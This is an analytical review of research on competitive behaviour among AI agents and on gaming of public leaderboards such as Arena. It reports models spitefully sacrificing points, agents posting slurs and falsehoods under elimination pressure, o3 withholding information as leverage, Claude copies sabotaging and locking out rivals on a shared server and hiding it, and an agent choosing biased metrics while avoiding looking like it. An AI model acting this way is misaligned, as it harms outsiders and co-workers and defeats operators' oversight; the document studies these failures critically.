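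A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A, even though the peer gets more. Choosing B gives the model one point less and the peer six points less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, while Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that hurt the peer more, even when this lowered its own score. Llama also became more aggressive in another set of options after learning that it was behind.

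It is harder to say why, because the instructions described a 100-point evaluation without making clear whether the goal was a high score or a higher score than the peer's. Claude explained that a small lead was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". It may have chosen B because it thought beating the peer was part of the task, rather than because it generally prefers to stay ahead.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also label the models inconsistently. In one set, the model could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for its peer, or 4 for itself and 2 for its peer. Mistral Small reliably chose the second option, and the paper describes that model as cooperative. Claude and DeepSeek made the same choice, but the paper suggests that their ethical explanations mask competitive behaviour. The second option reduces the combined score from 12 to 6, so mutual benefit is a poor explanation for any of the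 three models' choices.

The paper's "self-interest" score has a similar problem. It rises when a model gives up more of its own points, so a high score can reflect behavior that is closer to spite.

Some choices that look like rivalry were probably miscalculations. In the set just described, Qwen switched from an option worth 5 points to itself and 7 to the peer to the next option, which gives the model 1 point and takes 1 from the peer. Qwen gave up four points to lower the peer's score by eight, which put it two points ahead. The option worth 4 to Qwen and 2 to the peer would have produced the same lead, and Qwen would have given up only one point. In another case, DeepSeek chose to lose three points while the peer lost four, and described the resulting gap as favouring the peer when it favoured DeepSeek.

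Every conversation included information about who was ahead. No control group reconsidered its choice without that information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being ahead or behind from the effect of a second chance. The scores also average over different situations, and the paper presents them mostly as heat maps and selected explanations. They show that some models will give up points to hurt a peer, but not how often a particular comparison makes them do so.

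The researchers also adapted four questionnaires about human envy. In one answer about a rival's intelligence, Gemini 2.0 Flash called "the audacity of a lesser model" infuriating. But the questions used emotional phrases such as "it eats me up inside", which prompt the model to play an envious character, so these answers are much weaker evidence than choices with points at stake.

### Harmful choices on a leaderboard

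Agents on a leaderboard may break rules or harm outsiders even when they can do little to damage one another. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) simulated a social-media market in which agents posted memes about real events. Each round, an agent read about an event, then chose a meme and a community to post it in. The agent earned "karma", a score modelled on upvotes.

Some of the memes used slurs, mocked disabilities, presented false claims as fact or advocated harm. The victims were people outside the competition, so posting these memes did not sabotage a rival. The simulation removed 30% of them and deducted karma from the agents that posted them. The agents knew about this risk but had to judge for themselves which memes were harmful and how much each might earn.

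If a meme has a base value of b, a harmless one posted in the right community earns 6b. A harmful one earns 6b if it survives and loses 4b if it is removed, so its expected value is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had somewhat higher base values, but not enough to compensate. The best harmful choice was worth 2,854 karma on average, compared with 5,425 for the best funny, harmless one, and was the worse choice in all 98 events. Choosing harmful memes was therefore not worthwhile in this market, although the agents couldn't calculate this exactly.

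Ten models then played in one tournament, where a live leaderboard showed everyone's karma and standing. Posting in the same community as another agent reduced both agents' earnings for the round by 30%, and posting the same meme reduced them by 15%. The table compares each model's harmful choices in the tournament with its choices when it played alone with a target it could easily reach.

| Model | Final karma | Harmful choices, tournament | Harmful choices, alone |
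|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% | 26.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 72.4% |

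The three agents that chose harmful memes least often finished at the top, and the two that chose them most often finished at the bottom. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harm and success, though an ordinary correlation across these ten results is about 0.88. They estimate that nine of the ten agents would have earned more if each harmful meme had earned that agent's average for a high-quality, harmless one. General ability may still explain some of the difference in the final standings, since agents also had to understand the event and find the right audience.

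The tournament doesn't show that ranking increased harm. Six models chose harmful memes more often in the tournament than when they played alone, and four chose them less often. The two set-ups also differed in ways besides the leaderboard, and karma did not depend on rank. A proper test would run the same tournament with and without the rankings.

Being behind seems to have made little difference to how often agents chose harmful memes. The rate was 37.2% for agents above the median and 37.8% for those below it. Both rates are lower than the average of about 46% for all ten agents in the table, so they evidently leave out some decisions.

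Sakib and colleagues also report that removal did not deter harm. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. But agents that often post harmful memes have more posts removed, so the two Gemma models would contribute many choices to the 63.3% figure even if removal had no effect on them. To measure deterrence, the researchers would need to compare the same agent's choices after removals with its choices after similar posts that, by chance, were not removed.

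The clearest cause of harmful choices in *MemeEconomy* was a threat to the agent's continued participation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average, when they played alone under a demanding target, a threat of elimination and a story of past failure. A test with three models separated these elements. Telling agents to pursue karma aggressively did not increase harm, and neither did a higher target alone. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

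That rule depended on an agent's own karma, so it was an absolute reward with a cut-off rather than a relative reward. It could in theory make a gamble sensible, because an unlikely high payoff may be an agent's only hope of survival. But agents had little need to gamble here. An example prompt required 1,365 karma per round, far less than a good harmless meme could earn, even in a community that was only a moderate match.

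The category of harmful choices was also broad. The researchers sorted 380 of them by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy. The percentages therefore measure willingness to post risky material more than willingness to cause serious harm.

### Help that costs nothing

Agents can hold a rival back by withholding useful information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents would do this when sharing cost them nothing and they had instructions to help. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Agents could request pieces from one another, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Each task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, and agents earned nothing for sending information.

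All agents were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. This corresponds to k = −9 in the formula for relative reward, because each agent values the revenue of each of the nine others as much as its own. An agent that ignored the instruction and cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to sharing. Deliberate withholding makes sense only if k is above zero, or if the agent mistakenly expects something in return.

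To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every necessary request and agents decided whether to answer. In another, the system answered every request and agents decided what to ask for. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple, fully cooperative program completed. The last column shows how output changed from normal play when the researchers hid other agents' revenues and some additional information.

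| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +4% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +22% |
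| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +114% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when the system answered its requests but very poorly when o3 agents had to answer one another. About 39% of its private reasoning entries contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the simulation had no market and the instructions called for cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no entries of this kind.

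Deliberate withholding is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for o3, but not all of it. When the system sent the requests, o3's agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had all the information. The automated requests may have distracted them from work they could finish.

Distraction is an even better explanation for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent the requests, a change that should have made its work easier. In normal play it had answered about 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its reasoning contained clear language about withholding. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that failed to cooperate, but receiving too many messages could have produced much the same result.

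The last column of the table shows that output rose for seven of eight models when they could no longer see how much the others had earned. Comparison may have made the agents less helpful, much as rankings led some people to pay to lower others' scores, but the result doesn't establish this because the researchers also hid public system messages and the agents' records of their own past thoughts at the same time. Any of these changes could have raised output by leaving the model with less text to process.

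The response rates are also evidence against reduced rivalry as the main cause. If agents had become less competitive, they should have answered more requests, but five of the eight models answered a smaller share, including o3, whose rate fell from 60% to 51%. GPT-5-mini fits the rivalry explanation better because its response rate rose from 45% to 58%. For Sonnet 4 and o3, the changes in output were uncertain because the estimates overlapped widely.

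Clearer instructions helped most models. GPT-5-mini roughly doubled its output when agents had explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished work immediately. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information also helped, nearly tripling o3's output, though agents already following the group goal would not have needed the payment.

The same bonus might not be enough under relative reward. Suppose sending one piece lets a rival complete a $10,000 task that it would otherwise never finish. The average revenue of the sender's nine rivals rises by about $1,111, so the sender loses k × $1,111 in relative reward and gains the $1,000 bonus. Sharing is still worthwhile at k = 0.5, where the loss is about $556. Above k = 0.9, withholding is better despite the bonus.

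## Open-ended tasks and public leaderboards

In Kanchi's main experiment, agents interfered with a rival only when the prompt listed that action as an option. Agents that have a real computer and several hours to finish a job get no such list and must work out what they can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests of this kind and describes them in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

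### Three agents and one program

Each run of the main test involved three copies of the same Claude model, each working from its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a backend (the server side of a web service) written in Python. The researchers assigned each copy a different programming language and told it to convert the backend to that language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

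With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They interfered with each other's programs and access to the shared machine, and some disguised what they were doing. They had the administrative rights to do this, but nobody had suggested it.

Each of the three agents had an absolute goal, to get the backend running in its own language, and would have lost nothing if the others had succeeded on a separate backend. But because they all had to change the same one, an agent could succeed only if the other two failed or gave up. This made them competitors, even though no rule scored them against each other and no operator had set up a contest. An operator who checked only the reward rules would miss this conflict, especially if the three instructions came from different people. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it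 had seen in real use.

Some of the sabotage was probably defensive. An agent that finds its work overwritten has reason to protect it and may not be able to tell a hostile rival from one with conflicting instructions. The researchers could have measured how much this misunderstanding contributed by telling some groups about the conflict in advance. They could also have given each agent its own copy of the backend, which would have removed the benefit of sabotage.

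The closest comparison is another experiment in the same report, where groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game in a shared code base. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Anthropic describes this as poor coordination, not sabotage. The difference suggests that incompatible goals matter more than shared files, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

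### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. Some runs never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

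The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action sooner. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised in the project's files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

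The truce rate might also differ for a mixture of models, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. Three agents that reason alike may recognise each other's position more easily than three different models would, but they may also escalate in the same way.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest between their versions of the backend. The agent working in Rust expected Rust to win and looked for metrics that would favour it but seem neutral to the others. In its private reasoning, it told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their assignments.

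These agents had thus created their own rank-based reward, which ended a conflict that had begun without one. Comparing performance is less destructive than disabling a rival's work, but the agents still competed over which measure to use. They also decided among themselves which of the conflicting instructions to abandon, and a person might have chosen differently.

### A queue that nobody meant to block

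Agents can do as much damage without hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An example shows why this can happen under absolute reward. Suppose the system picks the next job at random from all the requests it has received. If five agents send 100 requests each, each has a 20% chance. An agent that sends 200 raises its chance to 33%. But if the others copy it, everyone is back at 20% and the system has twice as many requests to handle.

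Each agent ignores the load it adds, as users of a shared pool do when they take too much, but no agent needs the others to fail.

Anthropic attributes the flood partly to the agents' similarity, since if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. It suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules for using the system, but adds that the benefit depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The figures come from a single run, so they show how severe the crowding can become but not how often it gets that severe.

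### How votes make every score relative

In public rankings of AI models, the contestants are the companies and laboratories that develop them. The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, which was later called LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into ratings. It assumes that

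chance that A beats B = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. This chance depends only on the difference, a − b. If every model's strength rose by one, no result would change, so the votes can't show whether models as a whole have improved.

The ranking therefore needs a fixed reference point. One option is to set the average strength of all N models to zero. Model A's rating is then its own strength minus that average, which works out as

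rating = (N − 1)/N × (own strength − average of rivals' strengths)

Apart from the constant factor, this is the formula for relative reward with k = 1. Choosing another reference point shifts every rating by the same amount, so the gaps between ratings don't change. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's rating can change even when people vote on two other models, because those votes change the estimated strength of its rivals.

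The gaps between models on public leaderboards are often small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model at the time of their study won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. On Arena's scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, that is a gap of about 56 points. A developer that gains a few points can therefore pass several rivals. Rank also matters commercially, because customers and investors take notice of it.

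A developer nevertheless has few ways to make a rival's model perform worse, because the models answer separately and neither company controls the other's system. The theory therefore predicts that developers will mostly work on their own scores, by improving their models or by exploiting how the ranking measures them.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this ranking using data on two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. A later conference version, which doesn't name Meta, adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which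 ranked second.

Choosing the best of several scores can raise a rating even if the variants are equally good. Each score depends on both the variant's strength and luck in the votes, and the highest score is probably partly due to good luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

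LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the study on the grounds that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that may submit twice and keep the higher score benefits from this noise.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias disappears as new votes come in.

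The test with identical copies, which had margins of error of about ±21 points, allows a rough estimate in between. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true strength. That could move it up several places in a field as close as the one Hays and colleagues describe, at least until further votes corrected its score.

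Private testing also helps a developer find a variant that voters really do prefer. The Decoder quotes the site's operators as saying that helping models suit people's preferences is "a positive thing". But a variant that wins more votes on this site is not necessarily better for other purposes.

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can also gain by publicly entering copies of the same model, even if all voters judge by the same standard. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect because each copy gets its own chance of a lucky score. Each copy is also a new competitor that can raise or lower the other models' ratings, but this effect is small when there are many votes.

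Their remedy requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower score. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,052 and copy 2 scores 1,069, both get 1,052. If the scores are reversed, copy 1 keeps its 1,069. Either way, the developer's best score is what copy 1 would have received on its own, so entering the second copy doesn't help. This protects the ranking only if developers enter all their copies publicly, because it can't correct for variants they test privately and then withdraw.

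### Who received the votes

Arena's users provide a limited number of votes and prompts, so a model that appears in more comparisons leaves fewer for the rest. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%.

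Extra appearances give a developer more prompts it can train on. To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with a version of Llama. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on a set of Arena prompts, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On a separate test of general knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

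LMArena objected that this experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, not live votes. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps a model answer prompts like Arena's, but not how many points the data would add to the model's public rating.

Another disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the official statistics, and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The study counts those models separately. Its figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

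Testing many variants is somewhat like hoarding, because every variant draws on the same supply of volunteers. When Singh and colleagues increased their own entries from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer with 27 variants may be taking far more than it needs to evaluate one release. LMArena says large laboratories submit more models because they develop more. The operators also decide how often each model appears, so developers are only partly responsible for the imbalance.

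Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its competitors. LMArena, which was defending its own product, said every developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

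### What the operators have changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a stated number of private variants, for example three at a time. The policy Arena (2026) published on 30 April includes neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw them. Arena shares the results only with the developer.

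Other parts of the policy do address the criticism. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the public version has enough new votes. This makes a lucky score less valuable, but developers still benefit just as much from finding the variant that voters like best. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. In 2025, Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, compared with 47 that the operators had officially listed as retired.

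Publicly available models normally have an equal chance of being selected for a comparison, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. At least one model in every comparison must be public, and at least a fifth of comparisons must involve only public models. The operators have also kept a public log of changes to the method, which LMArena (2025) mentioned in its September policy.

### Raising one's own score and lowering a rival's

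The clearest case of a developer tailoring an entry to the ranking also involves Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced in April. They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A user who chose Llama 4 because of the first score would have received a different model from the one that earned it.

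This misrepresents the developer's own product but does not alter its rivals' models, so it is closer to cheating than to sabotage. Together with the private tests, it is good evidence that developers adapt their entries to a ranking. Both are weaker evidence of cheating, because the operators allowed private testing and described the Llama 4 case as a difference in interpreting their policy.

There is much less evidence that developers try to lower their rivals' scores. Fleisig and colleagues use past voting data to show that dishonest participants could move a model many places in the rankings by manipulating votes, prompts or entries. They don't show that any developer has done so. Developers would have good reason to hide such manipulation, so the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen.

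Competition can also take the form of ordinary improvement. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics. Each developer's payoff is

average win rate against rivals − cost of investment

Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so developers' win rates average 50% however much they invest. If they all improve equally, all have paid for the improvement but none wins more often. Their users still get better models, so the effort is useful to others, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments.

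The model can't predict when developers would damage one another's products, because it doesn't give them that option. But it helps explain why a relative score might lead to better products when sabotage isn't possible.

Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. For every 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next releases improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53% over the tenth-placed model and by 66% over the fiftieth. Some developers, such as Cohere in creative writing, still had lasting strengths.

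These results match the model's predictions, but the researchers do not claim that the ranking caused them. Weak areas may be easier to improve, and developers learn from one another's published methods. If the field has become more crowded for any of these reasons, a small dishonest gain can now move a model past more rivals. Developers may therefore have more incentive to manipulate scores, even if their scruples have not changed.

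### Secrecy in an agent contest

A competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference provides some evidence about how people behave when they design agents for a ranking. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which twenty-five research teams submitted agents for text-based social situations, such as workers deciding whether to strike. All the agents used the same language model, so the teams competed on the code and instructions around it.

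The organisers designed most of the situations so that an agent would earn more by cooperating. They then ranked the agents against each other. In the first part of the final evaluation, the agents played with characters the organisers had prepared, so a team had no direct way to damage another team's agent. Only the best few agents later played together.

During development, teams could submit one version a day and see the results on a public leaderboard. In a survey afterwards, the twenty teams that responded commonly reported watching the leading agents and adjusting their own designs in response. A few hid parts of their designs, often by giving their agents uninformative names, because other teams were using the names to guess how the agents worked.

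Concealment keeps a rival from learning something but does not make the rival's existing agent worse, so it is closer to the withholding of information that Yadav and colleagues studied than to sabotage. Contestants in Gürtler and Münster's theory also have reason to hide their strength, but they do so to avoid attack, whereas these teams wanted to avoid imitation.

One team went further and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. The team described the contest as zero-sum, even though the organisers had rewarded mutual gains. This is only the team's account of its intentions, and it doesn't show that the strategy worked or that the ranking inspired it. The winner described its agent as looking for common ground while keeping its own profit in mind.

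### Separating the ranking from everything else

Evidence from open-ended tasks and public rankings covers behaviour and incentives that a controlled experiment leaves out. Anthropic's agents devised forms of interference that no prompt had listed. Experimenters who fix the set of harmful actions in advance would have missed these. Arena's developers had money and reputation at stake, and could change their behaviour when the rules changed.

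But this evidence can't isolate the effect of being ranked, whereas Kanchi did so by changing only the reward rule. Every developer on Arena is ranked, so there is no similar unranked group to compare them with. A developer might also test 27 variants because it wants more customers or has to choose a version for release anyway. The Concordia survey has the same limitation, since all the teams saw the leaderboard and also wanted to win the contest.

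Researchers could make a better comparison when a site changes what it ranks. If Arena added a leaderboard for one language, they could check whether developers then submitted more variants tuned to that language than to similar languages without a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site added a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Those figures describe users' prompts, however, and testing developers' behaviour would require records of their private submissions, which Arena does not publish.
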